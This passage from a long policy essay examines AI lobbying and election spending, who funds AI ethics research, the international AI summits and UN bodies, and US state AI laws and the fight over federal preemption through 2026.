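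Disclosure forms also miss some of the contact between companies and Congress. In June 2026, as Congress prepared to consider AI legislation, an industry nonprofit flew a dozen congressional aides to Austin to meet executives and lobbyists from Google, Nvidia, Dell and Samsung. Some of the aides worked for the co-chairs of the House Democrats' AI task force, according to *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* (Shaw, 2026). Another nonprofit has taken staff on trips that included a stay at a five-star hotel in London. Sludge's *AI Lobbyists Are Flying Congressional Staffers Around the Country on Luxury Trips* (2026) found that 12 of that nonprofit's 15 advisers were current or recent corporate lobbyists. The trips are good evidence that companies have access to congressional staff, but nobody has linked them to a particular clause in a bill.

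AI companies and investors have put larger sums into elections. Much of the money goes through super PACs, political committees that can raise unlimited amounts as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, which supports candidates who favour light national rules, said it raised $125 million in 2025. Its main backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Meta planned to spend $65 million on state elections through its own committees. On the opposing side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want AI safeguards.

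By early 2026, opponents of stricter AI rules had declared several times as much money as supporters, and much of the supporters' money came from Anthropic, a leading AI company. AI ethics researchers have no comparable fund. Anthropic decides where its money goes, though the researchers may benefit when it helps a candidate who shares their aims.

### How companies turn money into influence

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, draws on 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024. The interviewees included congressional staff, academics, think tank researchers and grantmakers, but nobody then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. Wei and colleagues showed them a list of ways industry might influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI in the United States.

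| Channel | Interviews that raised it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Arguing that regulation would help China win an arms race |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings and dinners with officials |
| Academic capture | 10 | Paying for laboratories and research centres |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding details of training data |
| Status | 7 | Treating company engineers as the only real experts |
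| Media capture | 7 | Sponsoring articles and events |

An AI ethics researcher said that companies keep attention on chatbots and image generators so that police and military uses escape notice. The researcher also complained that companies treat diversity in generated pictures as the "holy grail" of ethics, although it is a tiny part of the problem. A former congressional staffer compared debating technical details with a company to arguing with the military about its own statistics, because companies know more and can always produce more numbers. A union or tenants' group that could have contributed to a political debate has nothing to add to a technical one.

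Most interviewees feared that industry would get weak rules or none. Only three discussed the danger Raji had described, that large companies could use regulation to keep out competitors. One of the three thought it irrelevant because training a model can cost a billion dollars.

Even so, most of the experts interviewed did not think companies had captured American AI policy, although many worried about industry's influence. The experts also named 14 different goals for AI regulation, and it is hard to agree on when companies have overridden the public interest without agreeing on what that interest is.

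The interviews show which channels informed people noticed in early 2024, but they don't measure how well each one works. Wei and colleagues found their experts partly through referrals, and most of the election money came after the interviews. They also left out influence by anyone other than companies, which is a significant gap because they did the study at RAND, where Open Philanthropy's grants had raised questions about that kind of influence.

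*Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) examines how technical work can weaken regulation. It borrows the legal scholar Tim Wu's distinction between avoiding a law and changing it. One of its examples of avoidance is federated learning, which trains a shared model on data that stay on users' own devices. In 2021 Google told the European Commission that such methods could make it impossible to give authorities the direct access to datasets that the draft AI Act required. If so, a technique that protects users' privacy would also stop regulators from checking the data for bias.

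Their main example of changing the law is the testing of advanced models. Companies describe their tests as rigorous when they defend voluntary safety policies, but describe the science of testing as immature when legislators propose binding rules. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in 2024 that this immaturity was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". Companies also help fund research on testing, and the voluntary system looks more respectable when governments and universities take part in that research. AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* describes a similar pattern, in which companies welcomed testing agreements with the US AI Safety Institute but much of the industry fought a narrow Californian bill.

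The two positions can be consistent, since a test may be good enough to guide a company's own decisions but too unreliable to write into a statute. Yew and Judge analyse company documents and do not measure whether these arguments changed any law. They point out that Google asked for an open-source exemption from the AI Act and that the final Act contains one, but many independent developers also wanted an exemption. They also accept that the techniques may provide the protection companies advertise.

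*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) surveys such tactics more broadly. It sorts them into 27 patterns and identifies 249 examples in 100 news articles about the AI Act negotiations and three international summits. The most common were claims that regulation stifles innovation, and breaches or contentious readings of existing law. The count depends on what journalists chose to report around these four events. Some examples may also reflect sincere belief rather than corporate influence, such as a minister saying that regulation slows innovation.

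### Who pays for AI ethics research

Yew and Judge took part of their argument from the scholar Rodrigo Ochigame, who argued in 2019 that technology companies had promoted "ethical AI" to steer governments towards voluntary principles and technical fixes for bias. AI ethics researchers therefore had good reason to recognise this tactic, but many of them depended on company money.

The large majority of academic computer scientists have at some point worked for a big technology company or received money from one, according to Casper and colleagues. An AI ethics researcher told Wei and colleagues about talking with a small group of strong critics of corporate influence at the field's main conference. When asked, a large share of the group said they had at some point been affiliated with Google's DeepMind. Universities also lack the computing power to study the biggest models, so their researchers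 often need a company's cooperation.

Policymakers may not notice such ties when they invite professors as independent experts. In February 2024 Representative Ro Khanna held a closed roundtable with academics on AI's effects on work, education and elections. The Tech Transparency Project obtained the guest list and reported in *Working the Refs* that people with links to the industry dominated it. One was Fei-Fei Li, who co-directs a Stanford institute that Google and Microsoft support. The people listening should know about such links, even though no one can infer from them what a professor said at the meeting.

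Foundation money can make people cautious too. Two biosecurity researchers who doubted that AI greatly increases the risk of bioweapons would speak to Politico only anonymously, because funders linked to effective altruism supported their organisations. An ethics institute that depends on grants from two or three foundations could have the same difficulty criticising them. But foundation-funded work can still criticise funders. In May 2023 the MacArthur Foundation helped pay for a workshop of 53 researchers, advocates and people affected by AI. The resulting report, *Community Driven Approaches to Research in Technology & Society* (Venkatasubramanian, Gebru and colleagues, 2024), said that grants reward people with academic credentials over those who know the harms at first hand. It recommended that funders pay community groups directly, consult them when designing grant programmes, and allow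 more time for building relationships.

Disclosure is the simplest remedy. David Skaggs, a former chair of the board that oversees the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted "full disclosure" of who stands behind congressional fellows. The same rule would cover company-funded fellows and professors, and people with unlisted business ties who write policy proposals. But most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed doubted that transparency would be enough. Stretton would go further and keep fellows away from subjects in which their funders have an interest, although senators would have little use for AI fellows who could not work on AI. Birhane and colleagues want binding limits on contact between government and industry, like those campaigners sought for tobacco.

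Public funding would address the cause more directly. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that hasty regulation can lead to capture, because lawmakers who do not understand a technology turn to the dominant companies for expertise. Wei and colleagues recommend more technical staff in government, independent funding for research, and public computing facilities. Zwetsloot also supports more technical staff in government, and hopes that programmes like Horizon will one day be unnecessary. But public money also comes with conditions. A British minister, for example, told the Alan Turing Institute to concentrate on defence.

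Researchers can also refuse company money, as several did after Google dismissed Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell. In 2021 Luke Stark, who studies the ethics of AI at Western University in Canada, turned down a $60,000 award from Google. Black in AI and Queer in AI, which support researchers from under-represented groups, stopped accepting Google's sponsorship. An established professor may be able to replace a lost grant, but a student who refuses funding may be unable to afford travel to a conference. Researchers who refuse can also lose access to data and models that only the company has.

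An institute that refuses corporate funding depends more on foundations, whose grants to AI ethics groups have been modest. The Ford Foundation's 2023 grant to DAIR, for example, was less than half of what Open Philanthropy had set aside for its first 15 fellows.

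## International AI summits and the United Nations

Since 2023, governments have held four international AI summits, and the United Nations has set up a scientific panel and a regular conference on AI. None of these can make binding rules, but they affect which problems national governments take up. AI ethics researchers had little say in the first summit, at Bletchley Park in England. They have had far better access since then, mostly to non-binding meetings and reports.

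### Who was missing from Bletchley

Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, hosted roughly 150 people from governments, companies, universities and civil society at the AI Safety Summit on 1 and 2 November 2023. The first day's sessions on risk covered misuse of frontier AI, unexpected jumps in its abilities, loss of control, and its effects on society, including bias and elections. The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration. In it, they warned of possible catastrophic harm from the most advanced models and mentioned human rights, fairness and privacy more briefly.

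Two days before the summit, more than 100 organisations and individuals sent Sunak an open letter calling the summit a missed opportunity. The organisers of the letter were the Trades Union Congress, which represents most British unions, and two campaign groups, Connected by Data and the Open Rights Group. They complained that the guest list favoured large technology companies and marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI. Some critics of the industry did attend, including AI Now and the Ada Lovelace Institute, so the complaint was fairer about unions and community groups than about ethics researchers as a whole.

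People who were not invited to the summit held their own events. The AI Fringe, a week of public talks based at the British Library, covered subjects such as work and inequality. Connected by Data brought 11 randomly selected members of the public to the talks, who asked for citizens to have a continuing role in governing AI.

Vice President Kamala Harris also took up the critics' argument in London that week. She asked whether it was not "existential" for an elderly man to lose his health cover because of a faulty algorithm. The Coding Rights letter had made the same point about refugees that spring. Harris's staff may have taken it from the letter or from the ethics researchers who had worked in the White House, but either way, US policy now included a phrase that critics had used against the extinction warnings.

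### Four summits compared

| Summit | Who took part | What the agenda named as the problem | What was signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Roughly 150 invited guests | Misuse and loss of control of frontier AI | A declaration by 28 countries and the EU |
| Seoul, May 2024 | A smaller group; leaders met online | Safety, with innovation and inclusion added | A declaration by ten countries and the EU; safety commitments by 16 companies |
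| Paris, February 2025 | More than 1,000 people from about 100 countries | Public-interest AI, work, innovation and culture, trust, and global governance | A statement by about 60 countries and organisations, without the United States or Britain |
| Delhi, February 2026 | Delegations from about 100 countries, and a large public exhibition | Unequal access to AI and its benefits | A declaration by more than 80 countries, including the United States, Britain and China |

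The most specific promises made at Seoul concerned safety. Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and China's Zhipu AI, agreed to define the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep it below that level. No government could enforce this, but many of the companies later published safety frameworks. MacCarthy (2025), in *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance*, describes Seoul as concentrating on safety "to the exclusion of almost all other AI concerns", which is too strong given the summit's other two themes.

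India, which hosted the fourth summit, focused more on access to computing power, data and skills. The summit's declaration was voluntary and general enough for the United States and Britain to join. Several AI companies also promised to share data on how people use their models and to improve testing in more languages. The second promise addresses the criticism in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* that developers neglected languages such as Dhivehi. But testing a model in a language is much cheaper than building one for its speakers, and the promise carries no penalty if the companies break it.

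### Who gained from Paris

The Paris agenda included much of what the Bletchley protesters had wanted. Work was one of its themes, the organisers consulted civil society beforehand, and the final statement called for inclusive and sustainable AI. Governments, companies and foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, launched Current AI, a fund for public-interest AI, with an initial $400 million. France also started a coalition on AI's environmental effects. Companies made no new safety promises comparable to those at Seoul.

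Safety researchers were angry about the Paris summit. Stuart Russell said, "You cannot have innovation without safety." Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute said Paris had "guillotined" the process begun at Bletchley. MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, was delighted by the break with Bletchley because he considers human extinction a far-fetched worry that distracts from real risks.

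But the real risks MacCarthy emphasises are biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and disinformation, which were not the main themes at Paris either. He also wants government testers to keep checking models for bias. When Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute days after the summit, he worried that it might stop doing so, and the institute did drop bias from its focus. Even if Paris was a defeat for people worried about extinction, it did not protect the ethics researchers' work.

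The summit went better for governments that wanted growth. President Macron announced €109 billion of investment in French AI, most of it private. The final statement gave priority to "making innovation in AI thrive". US Vice President JD Vance told the summit that "the AI future will not be won by handwringing about safety". Britain gave a different reason for not signing the statement, which it said was too vague on global governance and did too little on national security. In the same week, the European Commission said it would withdraw a proposed directive that would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to sue.

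The growth explanation better fits what governments did afterwards. A government can endorse sustainable AI and decent work without giving up any data centres, and France had already opposed binding rules for general-purpose models in 2023. Ethics researchers did benefit from the creation of Current AI, which can pay for public datasets and tools even if ministers lose interest. But they did not gain any requirement that companies or governments consult workers, report energy use or compensate people for harm.

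### The International AI Safety Report

The governments at Bletchley also commissioned a scientific report on advanced AI, chaired by Yoshua Bengio. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second edition of the *International AI Safety Report* shortly before the Delhi summit. More than 100 experts contributed, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers. The advisers could give only technical feedback, and the writers had full control of the text.

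Ethics researchers had good access to this work. The 24 senior advisers included Alondra Nelson, Arvind Narayanan and Vidushi Marda, an Indian lawyer who studies technology and human rights. Narayanan's co-author Sayash Kapoor and the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh were among the writers. About 30 civil society organisations reviewed the draft, including the Ada Lovelace Institute, Mozilla, several groups that work on catastrophic risks, and NASSCOM, the trade association of India's software industry. Eighteen companies also reviewed it, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

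The second edition nevertheless covers fewer of the subjects ethics researchers study. The 2025 edition had discussed bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. Bengio and colleagues dropped these in order to concentrate on "emerging risks", those that arise from the most capable models. Judging by the page numbers in the contents, the new chapter on risks is about 51 pages long:

| Subject | Approximate pages |
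|---|---|
| Loss of control | 8 |
| Cyberattacks | 7 |
| Biological and chemical risks | 7 |
| Influence and manipulation | 7 |
| Human autonomy | 7 |
| Scams, intimate images and other criminal content | 5 |
| Unreliable systems | 5 |
| Jobs | 5 |

The 2026 edition still covers present harms, such as criminals' use of AI for fraud and to make intimate images of people without their consent. But it has no separate section on discrimination or surveillance. A welfare official who wants to know whether software treats claimants fairly will find less help in it than in the first edition.

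Bengio and colleagues say they narrowed the scope after extensive consultation, so that their work would complement the new UN panel's. This is a sensible reason, because a short report can cover a few subjects in more depth. Staff of Britain's AI Security Institute, which had also dropped bias as a subject, made up much of the secretariat, but there is no evidence that they imposed the change. It is also not known whether Nelson, Narayanan or the other ethics researchers objected. They may have preferred to leave the dropped subjects to a body with a broader remit.

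The writers also come from a narrower set of places than the advisers. Almost every writer's listed organisation is in Europe or North America. The main exception is Concordia AI, a Beijing company that works on AI safety. Researchers at institutions in Africa and Latin America mostly served as advisers or reviewers. The African Centre for Technology Studies and India's Digital Futures Lab could comment on a draft but did not choose its subjects.

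### How the UN panel came about

The UN began with a wider group of advisers. In October 2023, Secretary-General António Guterres appointed 39 experts to advise him on governing AI. They included Nelson and Abeba Birhane, an Ethiopian cognitive scientist who studies bias in the datasets used to train AI. Other members included Nighat Dad, who founded Pakistan's Digital Rights Foundation, and Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem, a South African philosopher who had chaired the experts drafting UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics. The group also had executives from Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and Jaan Tallinn, a major funder of AI safety research.

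In September 2024 the group recommended an international scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue. UN members agreed to both in principle that month, and the General Assembly settled the details by consensus in August 2025. According to the UN record, the EU's representative had consistently prioritized the panel's scientific independence.

In *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) write that their AI ethics organisation, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, had proposed a panel to monitor AI's effects on society, and that this proposal "informed" the advisers' recommendation. It may have, but Canada and France had proposed an international panel on AI in 2018, and the idea had many supporters by 2023. The stronger evidence of influence is that ethics researchers were members of the group that made the recommendation,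 though the group also included people from companies and a safety funder.

More than 2,600 people applied or were nominated for the panel's 40 seats. The UN's telecommunications agency, its education and culture agency, and its digital technology office reviewed the candidates, according to Particle.news' *UN General Assembly Appoints 40-Member Scientific Panel on AI After Recorded Vote*. Guterres then submitted a list to the General Assembly, which approved it in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. A US diplomat called the panel "a significant overreach of the U.N.'s mandate and competence", according to WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China.

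Bengio is a member, but the panel is much less focused on frontier models than the EU's. It includes the Belgian philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, who writes on the ethics and politics of AI, and Aleksandra Korolova, a Latvian computer scientist who has tested online advertising systems for discrimination. Vukosi Marivate of South Africa and Joyce Nakatumba-Nabende of Uganda build language technology for African languages. Landes's *Despite Explosive US Opposition, UN Gives Green Light to AI Panel* also names Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner who has long campaigned against disinformation.

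The UN panel's powers are weak. It publishes assessments for governments but may not prescribe policy, and its remit excludes military AI. The EU's scientific panel can formally alert a regulator to a dangerous model, but the UN has no AI regulator. The UN panel also relies on support from an organisation in a financial crisis. Its members serve until February 2029, long enough to produce several reports.

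The panel released a preliminary report in July 2026. Hickok and colleagues say it presents evidence of human rights violations, growing harm to women and children, and damage to democratic institutions. These are mostly present harms, so the panel has begun to cover what Bengio and colleagues left out. Three months later, the Human Rights Council cited the report in a resolution, an early sign that diplomats are using it.

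### What governments talked about in Geneva

The panel presented its findings at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. More than 4,200 people from nearly 170 countries took part, about 28 times the attendance at Bletchley. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), by three legal scholars, examines the statements that governments submitted. The EU, Australia and Uruguay called for AI based on international human rights law. Japan, Türkiye, and the Group of 77 and China (a bloc of developing countries) did not mention human rights.

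The three scholars found more agreement on access to AI technology, and on the skills to govern it, than on rights. This is awkward for ethics researchers in Europe and the United States, who often argue in terms of rights. Many governments outside those regions are more worried about having no AI industry, too few computers and little say in the rules. The two concerns can be compatible, because a country that can test a foreign company's product in its own languages is better able to protect its citizens from it. But a government can also cite access when asking for surveillance technology.

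Even the consensus on the UN's role is fragile. On 25 November 2026 a General Assembly committee approved a Russian draft resolution on the panel and the dialogue by only 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reported that the EU accused Russia of trying to influence a separate UN process before talks had begun. Canada, Australia and New Zealand described their objections as mainly procedural, so a vote against the draft was not necessarily a vote against the panel. Zambia abstained because poor countries had no secure funding to take part in the next dialogue, in New York in May 2027, so researchers from those countries may be unable to attend even if they are invited.

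### The Human Rights Council's resolution

On 6 October 2026 the UN Human Rights Council, a body of 47 member states, adopted Resolution 63/15 without a vote. Thirteen states from four regions sponsored it. It was the Council's first detailed resolution devoted entirely to AI, according to legal scholar Yuval Shany's *Towards a global AI human rights law*, from the Institute for Ethics in AI.

The resolution asks governments to consider human rights when they write AI rules and to act against discrimination and other harms. It supports impact assessments, human oversight, access to remedies, and checks by companies on how their products affect people's rights. Many of these measures resemble the safeguards in the White House's AI Bill of Rights and the campaigners' demands for the EU AI Act. The resolution also supports technology transfer and access to open models for developing countries,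 and mentions languages with little digital data. La Télé's *IA : le Conseil des droits de l'homme alerte sur les risques humains* (2026) reports that the resolution calls for a ban on any application that does not respect human rights.

The UN human rights office recommended such a ban in 2021, according to Hickok and colleagues. After the Council adopted an earlier technology resolution in 2023, ARTICLE 19 urged states and companies, in its *UN* statement, to ban technology that cannot operate in compliance with human rights law. Campaigners therefore helped keep the idea under discussion, but UN officials had proposed it first. The call is so general that it leaves each government to decide which systems to ban.

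Governments led the work on the new resolution. Bangladesh announced the draft at a meeting in August on behalf of Egypt, Nepal and other sponsors, according to the United Nations' transcript, *Organizational meeting of the sixty-third session of the Human Rights Council*. It promised a "balanced" text that every member could accept. The UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, pressed for more, calling in September for "red lines" for AI and independent checks on its safety, as Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026) reported. In June, his office had published a report on how states should check AI for harm to human rights, especially in policing, welfare, migration and military use, according to CADE's *UN rights office calls for stronger human rights checks on AI systems*.

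Civil society's role is easier to document for the 2023 resolution, which Austria, Brazil, Denmark, Morocco, Singapore and South Korea sponsored. Global Partners Digital (2023), a British group that works on human rights online, says it gave informal written comments. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) says in *UN HRC resolutions offer crucial safeguards for civil society* (2023) that it contributed to the text. China and India distanced themselves from the resolution but did not demand a vote, according to Manila Bulletin's *UN rights council calls for AI transparency*.

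Wider agreement in 2026 may have required weaker language on some human rights issues. ISHR's *HRC63* (2026), a joint assessment by civil society groups, welcomes the new text's references to the environment, economic and social rights, and the concentration of wealth from AI. But the groups regret that the text does too little about AI surveillance and the freedoms of assembly and association, and they wanted stronger language on marginalised people. Egypt, one of the main sponsors, has imprisoned many of its government's critics, so strong language on surveillance would have been difficult for it to accept. No public record shows that the sponsors gave up such language to win support.

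The resolution has political force but creates no new legal duties. States that have ratified the main human rights treaties must already follow them when they use AI, and the Council has set this out in detail. Campaigners can cite the resolution to a ministry or a court, but nobody can sue a company for breaching it. The United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, withdrew from the Council in 2025.

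The Council will discuss AI again in June 2027, the same month Geneva hosts the next AI summit. Türk's office must deliver a report within a year of the resolution. The office's regular budget for 2026 is $221 million, 10% less than in 2025, and by August the UN had released only about 80% of it.

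## US state AI laws, federal preemption and data centre votes

US state legislatures can write AI rules that carry penalties, which the UN cannot do and Congress has rarely done. The Senate forums had produced little law, and in 2025 Trump replaced many of Biden's safeguards, so AI ethics researchers and rights groups increasingly took their proposals to the states. State legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, according to an industry count in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Technology companies responded by asking Washington for preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject.

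### Colorado's law on AI discrimination

In May 2024 Colorado passed the first broad state law on AI in important decisions about people. Its lead sponsor was Robert Rodriguez, the state Senate's majority leader, who had worked on the idea with legislators from other states. They wanted similar bills across the country so that companies would not face fifty different ones. Consumer Reports, a consumer group, supported the Colorado bill but wanted fewer exceptions. The bill's main tools were impact assessments, notice, explanations and appeal to a human, which AI Now and the White House's AI Bill of Rights had also proposed. The resemblance shows how far these ideas had spread, but not that any particular researcher got them into the bill.

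The 2024 Act covered AI that was a substantial factor in decisions about jobs, education, lending, housing, insurance, health care and some other services. Suppose an employer in Denver bought software that ranks job applicants. The employer and the software company had to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination", which included unlawful differences in outcome as well as deliberate unequal treatment. The software company had to tell the employer about the product's data, limits and known risks. The employer had to manage those risks, assess the software's impact every year and tell applicants that it was using the software. Rejected applicants could get reasons, correct wrong data and, where feasible, appeal to a human. They could not sue under the Act, because only the state's attorney general could enforce it.

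Governor Jared Polis signed the bill despite "reservations", according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026). Attempts to amend it failed in the 2025 regular session. Polis then called a special session, where public-interest and corporate groups could not agree on new terms. Legislators only delayed the law's start from February to June 2026, Government Technology reported.

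In April 2026 the Justice Department joined Elon Musk's company xAI in challenging the Act in federal court. This was the first time the federal government had tried to strike down a state AI law, according to LawFuel. The department argued that the Act's provisions on diversity treated people differently because of characteristics such as race. Three days later a magistrate judge paused enforcement at the parties' joint request. Attorney General Phillip Weiser confirmed that he would not enforce the Act that summer, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*.

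The legislature then replaced the Act by 57 votes to 6 in the House and 34 to 1 in the Senate, and Polis signed the new law on 14 May, so the 2024 Act never took effect. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the change to growing worries about overregulation, which had led Colorado to set up a bipartisan committee to recommend amendments. The federal lawsuit added pressure, but it can't fully explain the change, because Polis and many companies had wanted changes since 2024. Rodriguez himself sponsored the replacement, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*.

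The new law drops the duty of care and the annual impact assessments, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. It still requires companies to tell people before using an automated system, explain unfavourable decisions, and offer meaningful human review on request, according to Mondaq's *What to Know About Colorado's Repeal and Replacement*. The law takes effect in January 2027 unless xAI's lawsuit delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

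The White House's 2025 memo for federal agencies kept impact assessments but dropped the notice. Colorado's rewrite does almost the reverse. A rejected job applicant in Denver will learn that software was involved and can ask for a person to review the decision, but the employer isn't required to check whether the software rejects more women than men. Ordinary discrimination law still applies, but the applicant would have to obtain the evidence to use it.

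### California's law on frontier models

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, deals with catastrophic risks from the most advanced models. Newsom had vetoed a stronger bill the year before and asked a group of experts for advice. Rishi Bommasani, who had led the 2024 proposal on evidence-based AI policy, was one of the main writers of the group's report. It recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protections, all of which appear in SB 53.

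| | Colorado's 2024 Act | Colorado's 2026 replacement | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Developers and users of AI in important decisions | Developers and users of automated systems that "materially influence" such decisions | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue |
| Main concern | Discrimination | Decisions that people cannot understand or challenge | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
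| Main duties | Reasonable care, yearly impact assessments, notice and appeal | Notice, explanation, records and human review | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents, protect whistleblowers |
| Largest penalty | $20,000 per violation | $20,000 per violation | $1 million per violation |
| Outcome | Repealed before it took effect | Due to start in January 2027 | Took effect in January 2026 |

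SB 53 and Colorado's 2024 Act do not necessarily show that legislators care more about catastrophe than discrimination, because the two laws also differ in whom they regulate. SB 53 applies to a handful of rich companies. Anthropic, one of them, endorsed it, and many had already promised at the Seoul summit to publish similar safety frameworks. Colorado's Act applied to employers, banks, hospitals and landlords, most of which had never asked for an AI law and would have had to pay for compliance.

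Rules on discrimination have also done better where they extended an existing law. In October 2025 California's civil rights regulator began applying new rules that explain how the state's employment discrimination law covers automated hiring tools. The rules require employers to keep the tools' data for four years. They create no general duty of care for AI, and they attracted much less opposition than Colorado's Act.

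Connecticut combined the two kinds of law in 2026. Its new act covers AI in employment, companion chatbots, and whistleblower protections at frontier developers, according to Faegre Drinker's *Connecticut's AI Responsibility Act Brings New Rules for Developers and Businesses* (2026). AI bills had failed there in 2024 and 2025 after Governor Ned Lamont opposed them. He signed this one, although the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, asked him to veto it.

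### The Senate vote of July 2025

In May 2025, the House of Representatives made the first serious attempt at preemption by putting a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws into a large budget bill. Congress had no national AI rules to put in their place. In the Senate, Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, rewrote the ban as a condition on federal broadband money.

Opposition to the ban was unusually broad. Amba Kak of AI Now had testified against it, and rights groups explained which existing protections it would block. Safety groups such as Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and Encode lobbied against it because states were the most likely source of rules for frontier models. The Teamsters union, which wants states to require human drivers in self-driving lorries, asked senators to reject it. Child-safety advocates, including Common Sense Media, brought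 parents into the debate and had allies in both parties. Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors also objected.

The governors and child-safety advocates probably made the most difference, because Republicans controlled the Senate and were unlikely to defeat their own party's proposal at AI Now's urging. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, worried about children's safety and about her state's law protecting musicians from AI imitations of their voices. She briefly agreed to a five-year compromise with Cruz, then abandoned it and proposed removing the ban entirely. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it on 1 July.

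That margin overstates the opposition to the ban. Once the compromise collapsed, the ban's supporters had little reason to defend it in public, and even Cruz voted to remove it. Many of the 99 senators still wanted some form of preemption, and the companies kept asking for it.

### Preemption by executive order

On 11 December 2025 Trump tried again, this time without Congress, by signing an order directing the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws. The order also denied some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws. It criticised Colorado's Act by name, on the grounds that a ban on algorithmic discrimination might force AI models to produce false results. Trump also asked his advisers to draft a national law, but told them not to propose overriding state laws on child safety. He made no similar exception for laws on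 discrimination. The child-safety exception is a good sign of how much political weight child-safety advocates had.

The privacy group EPIC, which had also worked on the shadow report to the Senate, supplied much of the legal case against the order. Its director, Alan Butler, wrote that a president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement suggesting that federal rules could implicitly displace a law like Colorado's. EPIC replied that the commission had no power to preempt state law either. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) covers these exchanges.

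Colorado changed its law before any court had ruled on the Justice Department's arguments, so EPIC's legal argument remained untested there. California continued to defend its law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data, which xAI had also challenged. A district court refused to block the law. Open Markets Institute reported that civil society groups then filed a brief supporting it in the appeals court.

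### The Obernolte and Trahan bills

On 4 June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. For three years it would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but not laws on how people use them. In return, large frontier developers would have had to publish safety frameworks, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for violations. The draft defined a catastrophe using the same figures as California's SB 53, 50 people and $1 billion, so part of the state's approach had reached Congress in a draft that could have overridden its law.

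AI safety researchers had more to lose from this draft than AI ethics researchers. Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, whereas most of Colorado's law would have survived because it concerns the use of AI. Safety groups were therefore among the first to object. ARI's president, Brad Carson, called preemption a "generational mistake", and ARI paid for advertisements in Trahan's home state. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the attention to loss of control but did not think it justified the freeze, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

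Unions and consumer advocates also objected, as Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported, and the House Democrats' AI commission opposed the draft within hours. They had reason to worry even about a ban limited to state rules on AI development. If a state required the maker of hiring software to test it for bias before selling it, the maker could argue that the requirement regulates development.

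The sponsors spent seven weeks collecting responses and introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. It would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in only three areas: transparency about frontier risks, outside audits and incident reports. It expressly preserves general laws, rules for companies that use AI, and protections for children. The bill would also let the Commerce Secretary restrict a model until an imminent catastrophic risk had passed, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

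Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced" in a press release on Capitol Releases. Public Knowledge, a consumer rights group that had been fairly patient with the Senate's roadmap, also supported it. But the bill was still in committee when Congress turned to the elections. In September, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven AI bills had cleared a committee that summer and none had reached the House floor.

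Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress on 3 November. Sixteen days later Trahan, a Democrat, released a summary of a revised bill with "floor preemption", which would let states keep any law more protective than the federal one. This was the change the coalition had wanted, as Carson had complained in June that the draft turned a floor into a ceiling. But "floor" is a standard term in arguments about preemption, and the election may explain the change as well as the campaign does.

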